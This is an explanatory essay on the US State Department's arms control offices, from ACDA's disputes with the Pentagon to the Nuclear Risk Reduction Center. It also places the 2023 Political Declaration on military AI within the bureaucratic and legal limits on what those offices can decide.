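# The State Department's Arms Control Offices and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

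## What the State Department's arms control offices do and what they can decide

The US State Department's arms control offices negotiate limits on weapons with other governments, judge whether those governments comply, and try to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading. They answer to the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security. The department calls that official "T" and the bureaus below "the T family". From 2022 to 2024 the offices also worked on artificial intelligence. They paid for studies of its dangers, and in 2023 they launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration), a set of non-binding commitments for armed forces.

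The State Department's arms control offices produce international agreements, so they seem like obvious allies for someone who wants governments to agree on limits to dangerous AI. The U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter defines arms control as the limitation, reduction or elimination of armaments (among other steps) "under international agreement". But an agreement may bind only the other party, or may mainly open a market for American companies, and an official can build a good career on either kind. The offices' value as allies therefore depends on whether they lean toward restraint or national advantage, and on how much that matters when they can decide so little alone.

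### The offices and their names

President John F. Kennedy set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961 as a semi-independent agency, and it was often in dispute with the Pentagon. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, argued in the group's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) that without ACDA the United States would not have achieved the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 or the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The State Department absorbed ACDA in 1999, and the agency's work has since passed through several bureaus.

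| Period | Office | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1999 | ACDA | Advice to the president on arms control; negotiation |
| 1999–2005 | Bureaus of Arms Control, of Nonproliferation, and of Verification and Compliance | The old ACDA portfolio, in three parts |
| 2005–2025 | Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) | Stopping the spread of weapons and weapons technology |
| 2005–2025 | The verification bureau under new names, later Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC), then Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS) | Negotiating arms agreements and checking compliance |
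| Since July 2025 | Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN) | The combined work of ADS and ISN |
| Since July 2025 | Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) | Countering hostile uses of AI, cyber, space and other technologies |

The Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, which handles arms sales and military aid, has been part of the T family alongside these bureaus since 1999. Since the 2025 reorganization, T has also overseen the bureaus for counterterrorism and international law enforcement, for a total of five bureaus.

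### What the offices control

Their strongest power is over negotiations. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title gives the Secretary of State "primary responsibility" for preparing, conducting and managing American participation in all international arms control and nonproliferation negotiations, "under the direction of the President". The Secretary also prepares advice on arms control policy for the president. ACDA's director held these duties until 1999, when Congress replaced the word "Director" with "Secretary of State". Congress also repealed the old law's section on coordinating agencies and resolving their policy differences at that time.

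State also reports on violations. When the president refers a suspected breach of an arms control treaty for review by several agencies, the Secretary of State has 60 days under the U.S. Code to send Congress the result.

The State Department shares power over export controls with other departments. In January 2019, its *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security* page listed "directing and coordinating export control policies" among the under secretary's duties. State keeps the US Munitions List, the catalogue of military goods that need its license, and it has a say, along with the Defense and Energy departments, when the Commerce Department licenses goods with both civilian and military uses. State also works with the Pentagon on changes to its own list. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026) reports that in September 2026 State issued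 a rule, "with the concurrence of the Department of Defense", that takes some uncrewed underwater vessels of up to 8,000 pounds off the list, unless their makers specially designed them to navigate beyond tasks such as following waypoints and avoiding collisions.

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 2026 that his bureaus had a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion, nearly all of it foreign assistance (DiNanno 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). Arms control receives only part of that total, which also covers counternarcotics, counterterrorism and military aid.

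The offices own no weapons and set no military budgets. Federal law requires other agencies to give the Secretary information when they prepare proposals for nuclear weapons programs, or for other arms programs that would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million a year. The requirement also covers any program on technology "with potential military application" that the Secretary believes may significantly affect arms control, which is broad enough to include military AI. The law gives State information about such programs but no power to veto them.

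The arms control offices have less influence within the State Department than the organization chart suggests. Two former officials, Schwartz and Wier, write in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* (2025) that State's regional bureaus have "consistently pushed T to the margins", and that presidents of both parties have handed major nuclear negotiations to special envoys who sometimes ignored T's experts. Part of the problem is that the office is small. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Undersecretary for Arms Control and International Security* profile, which uses 2020 figures, lists an immediate staff of about ten people, and in 2024 the next-smallest under secretary's staff was almost 50 percent larger. In its last days, the Biden administration took three Indian nuclear entities off the export control list although India had not offered them for international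 inspection. Schwartz and Wier think a stronger T might have prevented this. Both want the office to grow, so they have a stake in the argument, but they also worked on nonproliferation at State and were close enough to see the office lose influence.

### How a position gets cleared

An official in ACN needs written authority from the Secretary of State or a delegate before proposing a binding limit on some military use of AI to another government. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, requires this authority even for exploratory discussions of a treaty or other significant agreement. The requirement is part of the "Circular 175" procedure, named after a 1955 circular.

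To get authority to negotiate an agreement, an official drafts a memorandum to the Secretary. The department's lawyers must clear it, as must its congressional liaison office, other interested bureaus, and any agency with "a substantial interest in the subject matter". The manual gives the Defense Department as an example. The official needs to make a further request for authority to sign. During the talks, she may not present any position as American that goes beyond her instructions, and each substantive change to the draft needs new clearance. According to an undated Coast Guard instruction to its own staff, the purpose is for agencies to reach consensus before formal negotiations start.

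If the Pentagon refuses to clear the proposal, the dispute moves to committees at the White House. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) has set how disputes move up through these committees since January 2025.

1. Policy Coordination Committees do the daily work. Assistant secretaries from the departments attend, and a member of the National Security Council staff takes the chair. The head of ACN or ET would argue the case at this level.
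2. The Deputies Committee brings together the second-ranking officials of State, Defense, Treasury, Energy and other bodies. The arms control under secretary is not among its regular attendees.
3. The Principals Committee is the cabinet-level forum. It can settle a matter only if every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains.
4. The National Security Council, with the president in the chair, takes what the principals could not agree on.

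The other principals cannot outvote the Secretary of Defense, because a formal objection from any one of them sends the question to the president. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' professional body, notes that in most administrations the president chairs National Security Council meetings relatively infrequently. A disputed AI limit would have to compete for time at one of those meetings, and the Secretary of State would have to think the dispute worth taking there. Most such proposals probably get weakened until the Pentagon can accept them, or stall at a lower level. The same rule lets the Secretary of State block a Pentagon proposal. On nonproliferation, the State Department in 2022 described the under secretary's office as leading the interagency process, which at least lets it write the first draft.

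### Treaties, political declarations and confidence-building measures

A treaty legally binds the United States and takes effect only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. Presidents also make binding agreements without that vote, under a statute, an earlier treaty or their own constitutional powers. Congress has restricted this practice for arms control. Only a treaty or a further act of Congress can oblige the United States to reduce or limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner." A binding cap on American military AI would probably require one of the two.

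A political declaration creates no legal duty, and the president can join one alone. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that for every non-binding instrument State had published under a 2022 reporting law, the department relied only on the president's constitutional authority to conduct diplomacy. The report's examples include a "Political Understanding" on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, evidently the Declaration. Such a text needs no Circular 175 approval, Senate vote or change in the law, and the next president can drop it just as easily. The reporting law also exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the Defense Department's own authorities, so two militaries could reach an understanding on AI without Congress receiving the text under that law.

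A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, advance notice or an exchange of data, lowers the risk that one side misreads the other without changing either side's arsenal. The term refers to a measure's content, which can take more than one legal form. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) traces the idea to the years after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. An agreement between the two navies on incidents at sea followed in 1972. Such measures are voluntary, according to the article, so they break easily. In 2023 Russia, already at war in Ukraine, stopped sharing data on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement. A similar channel for AI could also fail in a war,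 though the article adds that a rival's departure from an agreed practice can itself give early warning.

### Restraint, denial and advantage

The same piece of diplomacy can serve three aims. One is mutual restraint, which limits the United States as well as others. Another is denial, which limits only others, as an export control does. The third is advantage, which means increasing American military or commercial superiority.

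The Non-Proliferation Treaty can serve all of them. It commits its nuclear-armed members, including the United States, to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, a weak form of mutual restraint with no deadline. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and American officials enforce the denial side with visa refusals, export rules and requests to other governments to stop suspicious cargo. The treaty also protects trade in civilian nuclear power. In his testimony, DiNanno affirmed the good-faith obligation. He reported over 100 diplomatic approaches to stop shipments for illicit missile programs, and said that visa denials to protect sensitive technology had more than doubled in 2025, mainly for Chinese nationals. He also praised new nuclear cooperation agreements because the deals they allow "will be lucrative for U.S. nuclear industries and American workers".

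An official can thus honestly describe any of these activities as nonproliferation. Denying dangerous technology to other states may also make the world safer, and few people who fear nuclear war would want more nuclear states. But an American office can want to keep dangerous AI out of hostile hands without wanting to limit American AI.

### What pulls on the people in them

Negotiators build their reputations on agreements, and an arms control bureau with nothing to negotiate has trouble justifying its staff. Both therefore have an incentive to seek deals, sometimes for their own sake. The War on the Rocks article warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become "an end in itself". This incentive is only loosely one toward restraint, because a deal that binds the other side or sells reactors also gives the bureau work. The better case for a restraining culture rests on the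 "small but key cadre" of experts whom the Arms Control Association credits with much of the government's arms control work, and whose numbers it says Washington has cut since the Cold War. The association campaigns for arms control, so it would be expected to value them.

Political appointees above that cadre set the direction. DiNanno promised senators he would "reassess our participation in any agreement that constrains the United States". Appointees also come from different backgrounds. According to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Position Descriptions*, John Rood, who led ISN from 2006 to 2008, came from the National Security Council staff and had earlier worked on forces policy at the Pentagon. Thomas Countryman, who led it from 2011 to 2016, had been deputy chief of the embassy in Athens.

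Dependence on the Pentagon's consent has a less visible effect. Officials who need its signature on nearly everything have good reason to object sparingly and to present their work as a form of defense. The acting under secretary presented it that way in 2013, under a president friendly to arms control. The Council of American Ambassadors' *National Security and the State Department "T Bureaus"* opens with Senate testimony by a Marine general, James Mattis, and praises the bureaus for keeping America safe. This was probably sensible advocacy for a small office, but it meant accepting that others will judge the work by the standard of military security.

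The family of bureaus that negotiates arms limits also promotes arms exports. In the year before DiNanno's testimony, Political-Military Affairs cut the list of weapons that foreign buyers can obtain only from the US government, from over 125 items to 87. ACN helped rewrite drone export rules so that American firms could compete more easily abroad.

### Three tests

Officials of every administration say they want both peace and strength, so general statements of purpose don't show which way the offices lean. Three questions about the offices' conduct are a better guide.

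1. Did the office press for a limit that would bind its own side?
2. Did it do so against the Pentagon's objection?
3. Did the position survive a change of president?

Mutual restraint, unlike denial, binds one's own side. A confidence-building measure binds the United States only weakly, because the country gives up some secrecy but no capability.

Pentagon objections matter because a limit the military already wanted is little evidence of the diplomats' independence. Officials argue in classified memoranda and closed committees, and archives release those records decades late if at all, so the recent record will understate how much they disagreed. A documented dispute is strong evidence of independence, but the absence of one proves little either way.

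A position that belongs to the office, and not only to the people running it, should survive a change of president. A treaty remaining in force is not enough to show this, because it can do so while the officials in charge of it oppose it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, remained in force through three changes of president before it expired in February 2026. A position counts as surviving only if officials kept arguing for it under the new president, or if the new president kept it when dropping it would have been easy.

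## 1961–1999: the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency against the Pentagon

Historians can follow ACDA's disputes more closely than those of any later arms control office, because the government has declassified many papers from the agency and its opponents. The record is fullest for the 1960s, when ACDA repeatedly proposed limits on American nuclear weapons over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. ACDA won when the president agreed with it, but otherwise had little protection.

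### Why Kennedy wanted a separate agency

Before his election, John F. Kennedy complained that President Dwight Eisenhower had not taken arms control seriously enough, and he proposed a research institute for the subject. Eisenhower's government responded by gathering the State Department's supporters of a nuclear test ban into a small Disarmament Administration inside the department. James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at ACDA, describes what followed in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. When Congress created the agency, the Disarmament Administration became its negotiating arm, and most of the test ban's advocates left the State Department with it. ACDA also recruited a team of scientists, which State lacked.

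Goodby defends the separation by arguing that every older department had a higher priority than a test ban. For example, State's European experts cared most about West Germany's place in NATO, and the Atomic Energy Commission built the bombs. A president who heard only from them would seldom hear the full case for a treaty. Kennedy signed the law on September 26, 1961, less than a month after the Soviet Union announced that it had resumed nuclear tests.

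The *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) called ACDA "a new agency of peace" and named "ultimate world disarmament" as the goal. The same section required arms control policy to be consistent with national security policy as a whole. Congress gave the agency four jobs: conducting research, managing negotiations, informing the public, and running any inspection system that a treaty might set up. The rule that binding cuts in American forces require a treaty or an act of Congress also dates from this law.

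The director's position was deliberately ambiguous. He was "the principal adviser to the Secretary of State and the President" on arms control, but he carried out his duties under the Secretary's direction. *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, a reference article, calls this a "dual hat". It puts the agency's usual staff at only 200 to 300 people. Kennedy gave the first director, William Foster, the rank of an under secretary of state. At the signing, he promised that Foster would work closely with "the Secretary of State, with me and the White House" (*Remarks in New York City Upon Signing Bill*).

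The law also let the president set up a procedure for disputes. If ACDA and another department could not agree on a major matter, the president could hear the director's recommendation himself. In practice, disputes went first to the Committee of Principals. According to ACDA's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, the Secretary of State chaired the committee. Its other members were the ACDA director, the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the US Information Agency, and White House officials. ACDA's director therefore argued face to face with the Secretary of Defense, an opportunity today's under secretary cannot count on.

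Even so, ACDA was "no freer than any other agency to go its own way" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Its influence depended on the president's interest. In *The Man Who Made Arms Control 'Respectable'*, an interview in The Foreign Service Journal, Foster later credited Kennedy's support with making arms control respectable in Washington.

### The test ban, 1962–1963

Negotiators had discussed a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and the main obstacle was detecting underground tests. Seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavern. Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water were much easier to detect. A comprehensive ban would therefore need inspectors on Soviet territory, while a ban that left out underground tests would not.

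The Pentagon had long opposed delaying or limiting nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive, senior Pentagon officials and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed in the 1950s that the United States needed testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department urged Kennedy to end a testing moratorium in place since 1958, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of its published documents. Kennedy resumed underground tests that September, after three new Soviet explosions, and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

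ACDA drafted two treaties in the summer of 1962, one comprehensive and one limited. Foster preferred the comprehensive treaty but thought a fallback would be useful. The Committee of Principals spent most of its time on the complicated inspection rules in the comprehensive draft, and the limited one, in Goodby's words, "sailed through without much discussion". The United States and Britain presented both drafts in Geneva on August 27, and the Soviet Union immediately rejected both.

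The two sides then disagreed over the number of inspections. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept two or three a year, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately named such a figure. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten. Kennedy did not think the Senate would approve a treaty with only three, since his government had recently asked for twenty. A round of talks in New York collapsed in January 1963.

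ACDA kept pressing for the comprehensive ban. On April 17, 1963, Foster presented a new draft to the Principals. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), written by the CIA director, John McCone, records that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara supported the ban and that General Maxwell Taylor, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, opposed it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk seemed lukewarm, and most of the others gave no opinion. McNamara also wanted to be ready in case the treaty failed, and he agreed with Rusk that the United States should put more energy into its own testing program.

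The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) gave their reasons in a memorandum to McNamara. American sensors could not detect small underground explosions, so the Soviet Union could cheat by conducting such tests while the United States obeyed the treaty, and might develop better battlefield weapons and warheads for shooting down missiles. The Chiefs also pointed to a Soviet lead in very large bombs. They concluded that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology only through "an energetic test program in all environments".

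Better inspections could have addressed the worry about cheating but not the demand for superiority, because a perfectly verified ban would have stopped American tests too. The Chiefs said they did not oppose the concept of a fully effective ban, but their demand for superiority counted against almost any ban.

Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, helped Kennedy get around the deadlock. In March he had suggested sending special envoys to Moscow. The State Department's chief Soviet expert, Llewellyn Thompson, doubted that Khrushchev could take a new effort seriously, and Kennedy's first reply followed Thompson's advice. Foster then sent the White House a draft letter to Khrushchev that Goodby had written, and Kennedy used parts of it when he and Macmillan settled the final text by telephone and cable. The letter went out on April 15, and Khrushchev agreed to receive the envoys on May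 8.

In June Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere, as Foster had twice recommended in 1962. On July 9, at the National Security Council, Taylor reported that the Chiefs, each speaking as head of his own service, considered even the limited treaty against the national interest, and he asked for a review. McNamara opposed one, and Rusk said the time for it had passed. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow, where negotiators worked from the text of August 1962 and finished the limited treaty in ten days.

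The Joint Chiefs eventually reported no major problems with the treaty, after Rusk and Harriman assured them that it allowed underground tests and did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Even before that vote, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had begun preparing larger underground tests. The treaty kept fallout out of the air but allowed the Pentagon to go on developing new warheads.

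Goodby believes that without ACDA the decisions behind the treaty would probably have been delayed until a second Kennedy term. He wrote some of the documents himself and has reason to rate them highly. But he gives much of the credit to Macmillan and Kennedy, and he calls a navy captain, Edward Kline, "indispensable" in winning support inside the Pentagon. His most convincing point is that Washington had already cleared a treaty text when Khrushchev changed his mind in 1963.

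ACDA went back to the comprehensive ban under President Lyndon Johnson. By late 1964 it hoped improved sensors would reduce the need for inspectors. According to ACDA's history, the Joint Chiefs objected to relying on "prospective" technology and wanted the United States to insist on inspections until the new methods were "in being and proven". No comprehensive ban followed during Johnson's term.

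### The Nonproliferation Treaty, 1964–1968

ACDA's main opponent on nuclear nonproliferation was the State Department. State's European and policy planning offices wanted a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet with nuclear weapons under shared control, partly to satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb of its own. The Soviet Union refused any nonproliferation agreement that permitted the fleet. The United States maintained that the fleet and an agreement were compatible, and in April 1964 Johnson decided to keep pursuing the fleet and try to finish negotiating it by the end of the year.

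Less than six weeks after that decision, Foster proposed to the Committee of Principals that the United States offer Moscow a choice between the existing draft and a simpler agreement that banned only the manufacture of nuclear weapons by states without them. The simpler version avoided the quarrel over NATO's fleet by leaving out the clause on transferring weapons. Both versions required international inspection of those states' civilian nuclear work, and neither needed China's signature, which ACDA thought it could not get.

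ACDA also appealed to the concerns of the fleet's supporters, arguing in a paper that if India, Israel, Japan or Sweden built a bomb, West Germany would feel that it had accepted second-class status and the fleet would no longer satisfy it. Thompson was not persuaded. In August 1964 he told Rusk that promising Moscow not to give up control of the fleet's weapons "would damage important U.S. interests", as Goodby notes.

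Johnson let the Multilateral Force lapse at the end of 1964, more because of allied disagreement than because of ACDA's memoranda. The breakthrough with Moscow came between September 1966 and August 1967, and the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. In its official history, ACDA claimed "the leading role" in the negotiations. The agency's staff compiled that history for the White House, which asked them to be objective and to cover disputes with other agencies, but they did not use other agencies' archives. Rusk had also pursued a nonproliferation agreement since 1962, while officials below him defended the Multilateral Force. It is more plausible that ACDA did most of the negotiating than that it changed Johnson's mind.

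The treaty limited other countries far more than the United States, although Washington did give up the option of handing nuclear weapons to its allies. ACDA's achievement here was mostly to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. Its officials did argue for American restraint in a related dispute over missile defense, saying that a large U.S. system would damage the nonproliferation talks. The Joint Chiefs did not want to rest the nation's security on that argument, and in 1967 Johnson compromised on a small system.

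### SALT I and the cuts of 1973

President Richard Nixon made ACDA's next director, Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, which began in 1969. Smith wanted to stop missiles that could each strike several targets with separate warheads before either side deployed them. The United States led in this technology, and the Joint Chiefs did not want to give it up. In April 1970 Nixon approved an offer that included a ban but tied it to on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets refused, and the United States began to deploy the missiles that June.

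Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, settled important terms of the final agreements through a private channel to the Soviet ambassador, often without Smith's knowledge. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which sharply limited missile defenses, and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who sat on the Armed Services Committee, attacked the freeze because it left the Soviet Union with more launchers.

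Smith left at the start of 1973. The administration then cut ACDA's budget by about a third, replaced most of its senior officials and chose someone other than the agency's director to lead the SALT delegation. The new director, Fred Iklé, came from the RAND Corporation, a defense research institute, and was more skeptical than Smith of what agreements could achieve. The White House changed ACDA's outlook through these cuts and appointments, without amending the agency's statute.

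### Skeptical directors in the Reagan years

President Ronald Reagan chose directors who doubted the value of past agreements. Eugene Rostow had helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against the SALT II treaty of 1979. Reagan dismissed him in January 1983, partly because officials thought he was too independent in seeking a deal on missiles in Europe. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted against Rostow's successor, Kenneth Adelman, in a dispute over his experience and his commitment to arms control, but the full Senate confirmed him. Goodby believes interests opposed to the agency's original purpose "captured" ACDA at times, though he does not say when.

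The dispute over the ABM Treaty took place during Adelman's term. The treaty barred both sides from developing or testing missile defenses based in space. Reagan had started a research program on such defenses in 1983, and in October 1985 his administration announced that the treaty allowed development and testing if the systems used technologies based on new physical principles, such as lasers. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, had pushed for this broader reading. The State Department's own legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, provided the legal argument for it, concluding that the negotiating record supported the broader reading.

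Lawyers at ACDA defended the narrower reading, which the government had followed since 1972, but opposition from outside the agency had more effect. Allied governments and members of Congress protested, and Secretary of State George Shultz persuaded Reagan to accept a compromise. Reagan called the broad reading legally justified but kept the program within the narrow one. Congress then restricted money for tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993.

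Arms control continued under these appointees. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. But Reagan, Shultz and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, drove the effort, and ACDA mostly supplied expertise.

### The zero-yield decision, 1993–1996

When Bill Clinton took office in 1993, the United States was observing a moratorium on nuclear tests that Congress had imposed the year before. He extended it and opened talks on a comprehensive ban. The Pentagon and the nuclear weapons laboratories wanted the treaty to allow very small nuclear explosions, which they considered useful for checking the reliability of aging warheads. ACDA, under its director John Holum, argued for a ban with no exceptions. An exception would have let other nuclear powers demand their own, and would have made the treaty harder to defend to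 countries that had promised never to build a bomb.

Clinton decided on a zero-yield ban in August 1995, after a panel of outside scientists advised that the arsenal did not need such small tests. In return, he promised the military long-term funding for the laboratories to check warheads by computer simulation and other methods, and said he would consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer certify an essential weapon without testing. The Joint Chiefs accepted the decision on those terms.

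Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Senate rejected it in October 1999, six months after ACDA closed. The United States still has not ratified it, but its moratorium on explosive tests continued after the agency closed.

### Why Congress closed the agency

James Baker, Secretary of State under President George H. W. Bush, told Goodby in 1992 that he favored a merger and did not think bureaucratic rivalry had influenced his view. A panel that Goodby led for Baker nevertheless recommended strengthening ACDA or, failing that, moving it into the State Department, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The Clinton administration considered a merger in 1993 but kept the agency separate.

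Republicans won control of Congress the next year, and Senator Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, campaigned to close ACDA and two other foreign affairs agencies. The Arms Control Association blames congressional Republicans for forcing the merger. Clinton announced it in April 1997, days before the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Helms had held up in his committee. The timing suggests a bargain. The administration publicly described the merger in more neutral terms, as "part of the reinvention of the agencies which implement the nation's foreign policy" (quoted in SourceWatch's *U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*).

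Some of the arguments for merging were serious. Goodby, who chaired the task force that drew up the first plan for it, concedes that a separate agency can blur lines of authority and make it harder for cabinet officers to carry out one coherent policy. A small agency with one subject also offers its staff few career paths. Supporters in Congress promised savings, but merging an agency of a few hundred people could not save much. By the 1990s other departments had set up their own competing arms control offices, which Goodby attributes partly to their wish to match ACDA's influence. He counts this among the agency's achievements, though it also made ACDA easier to call redundant.

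Opponents of the merger feared the loss of an independent voice for arms control. A Secretary of State has to weigh an arms control proposal against alliances, trade and other disputes with the country involved, and may drop it before the president hears of it. ACDA's director could take a disagreement to the president even when the Secretary opposed the agency, as some of its disputes over NATO's nuclear fleet required. The merger ended that access, though Congress allowed the new under secretary to attend National Security Council meetings as an arms control adviser, but only at the president's direction.

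ACDA closed on April 1, 1999, and its staff moved into the State Department. The merger created the post of under secretary for arms control and international security (Kimball 2025, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*). Goodby and Koplow, in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*, have since argued for a new dedicated agency. Goodby's own version would make the agency's director a statutory member of the National Security Council, a stronger position than ACDA ever had.

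### How ACDA does on the three tests

ACDA pressed for limits on American weapons. The comprehensive test ban it drafted in 1962 would have ended all American nuclear testing. Johnson's January 1964 proposal to freeze the number of American and Soviet missiles and bombers also grew out of ACDA's work, as the agency revised an older plan for general disarmament.

Foster continued to pursue the test ban despite the Joint Chiefs' documented objections. McNamara helped ACDA by overruling his own generals on the question. The Pentagon could often accept the result because the strictest proposal had already failed, as the comprehensive ban did in 1963. The zero-yield decision is the best example of ACDA winning the stricter limit, and it required a president who had already committed himself to a ban and was willing to pay the laboratories for their consent.

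The agency's record across changes of president is weaker. Officials kept arguing for a comprehensive test ban under Johnson, but he had kept Kennedy's director and most of Kennedy's policy. Smith kept arguing for restraint under Nixon until the purge of 1973. ACDA could not save the test ban talks when Reagan ended them in 1982, and they resumed only after Congress and a new president had changed course. ACDA's staff often favored restraint, but presidents could replace the officials who represented them.

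## 1987–2026: how the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center passes messages between governments

In 1988, while ACDA was still open, the State Department opened a small office called the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC, renamed the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, or NNRRC, in 2021). Its staff work day and night, sending and receiving the messages that existing arms control agreements require and passing them to the parts of the US government that need them. They do not negotiate treaties or argue for limits. The center is a confidence-building measure that has kept running through very bad relations with Moscow, though it has exchanged far fewer messages with Russia since 2023.

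### The problem and the 1987 agreement

A government that detects what looks like a missile launch may have only minutes to decide whether it is under attack. In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow to exchange information on missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a 1983 report in which the senators' working group proposed that the two sides also stay in contact during a nuclear terrorism incident and discuss their nuclear doctrines and forces. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START and later the under secretary for arms control, so she knows the center well but is not a neutral judge of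 it.

Events later in 1983 supported the senators' case. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner on September 1. On September 26 the Soviet early warning system mistakenly reported five missile launches from the United States, and the officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to escalate the alert. In November Soviet officials misread a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer 83, as possible preparation for a real strike and raised the readiness of their forces. American intelligence agencies did not thoroughly examine until 1990 how frightened the Soviet leaders had been.

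Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to have experts explore the idea of nuclear risk reduction centers. The Pentagon seems to have been receptive, since it had already sent Reagan its own proposals for better crisis communication, including a fax machine for the hotline. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who pushed for the broader reading of the ABM Treaty, led the final talks in May 1987 with a member of the president's staff, according to the White House (1987). Secretary of State Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement that September.

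The agreement left out crisis management and the discussions of doctrine. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had trimmed the plan to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations, but CIA reports from the talks suggest otherwise. They describe the American side proposing several roles for the centers, including notice of military exercises, and the Soviet side insisting on a strictly nuclear function. The loss was also smaller than it looks, since two members of the senators' group had written in 1986 that most of the centers' work would be technical and would take place before a crisis.

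Under the 1987 agreement, which the State Department's page on it prints in full, each government sets up a center in its capital, staffs it as it sees fit, and connects it to the other by a dedicated link. At first the centers had to carry only two types of message, both about missile launches and both already required by agreements from the 1970s. The parties can add to the list as they reach new agreements, and either side may send other messages "as a display of good will". The messages are confidential unless the two agree otherwise. The agreement has no end date, but either party can leave with 12 months' notice.

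The Russian center is in the Ministry of Defense. Reagan put the American one in the State Department rather than ACDA, and his directive of early 1988 ruled out a crisis management role for it (White House, 1988). Its first director was H. Allen Holmes, the assistant secretary who ran State's politico-military bureau. A staff director managed the center day to day, and the Pentagon appointed the staff director's deputy. American messages go directly to the Russian military, whose officers are the people who would misread an American move, while Russian messages go to diplomats, who have to get them to the Pentagon quickly.

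### One notification from start to finish

New START was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and most of the messages between the U.S. and Russian centers were sent under it. Suppose that in 2019 a new solid-fueled intercontinental missile was ready to leave the Russian factory at Votkinsk.

The treaty's protocol required Russia to notify the United States at least 48 hours before the missile left the plant, according to the official article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*. The notice gave the type and number of missiles, the name and coordinates of the factory, and the missile's unique identifier, a code that stayed with it. The warning gave the United States time to watch the exit by satellite. Russia also had to report when the missile reached its destination, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START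 at a Glance*.

Russian officers wrote the notice in an agreed format. Each type of notification has its own standardized wording and layout, and New START notices all used Greenwich Mean Time. Moscow sent the message in Russian over the encrypted link to a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department. The line to Moscow uses both satellites and undersea cables, and the American center has two backup sites, according to Time, whose reporter visited in 2023.

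A watch officer at State then took over. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* explains that officers work in three eight-hour shifts, that one qualified in Russian must always be on duty, and that written procedures cover each type of message. The officer translated the notice into English, using software that can translate some of the formatted text automatically. If the matter was urgent, the officer telephoned the relevant military and intelligence agencies on a secure line before the written version was ready. The translation then went out through State's message system and networks shared with other agencies. Later notices updated the treaty's database of weapons.

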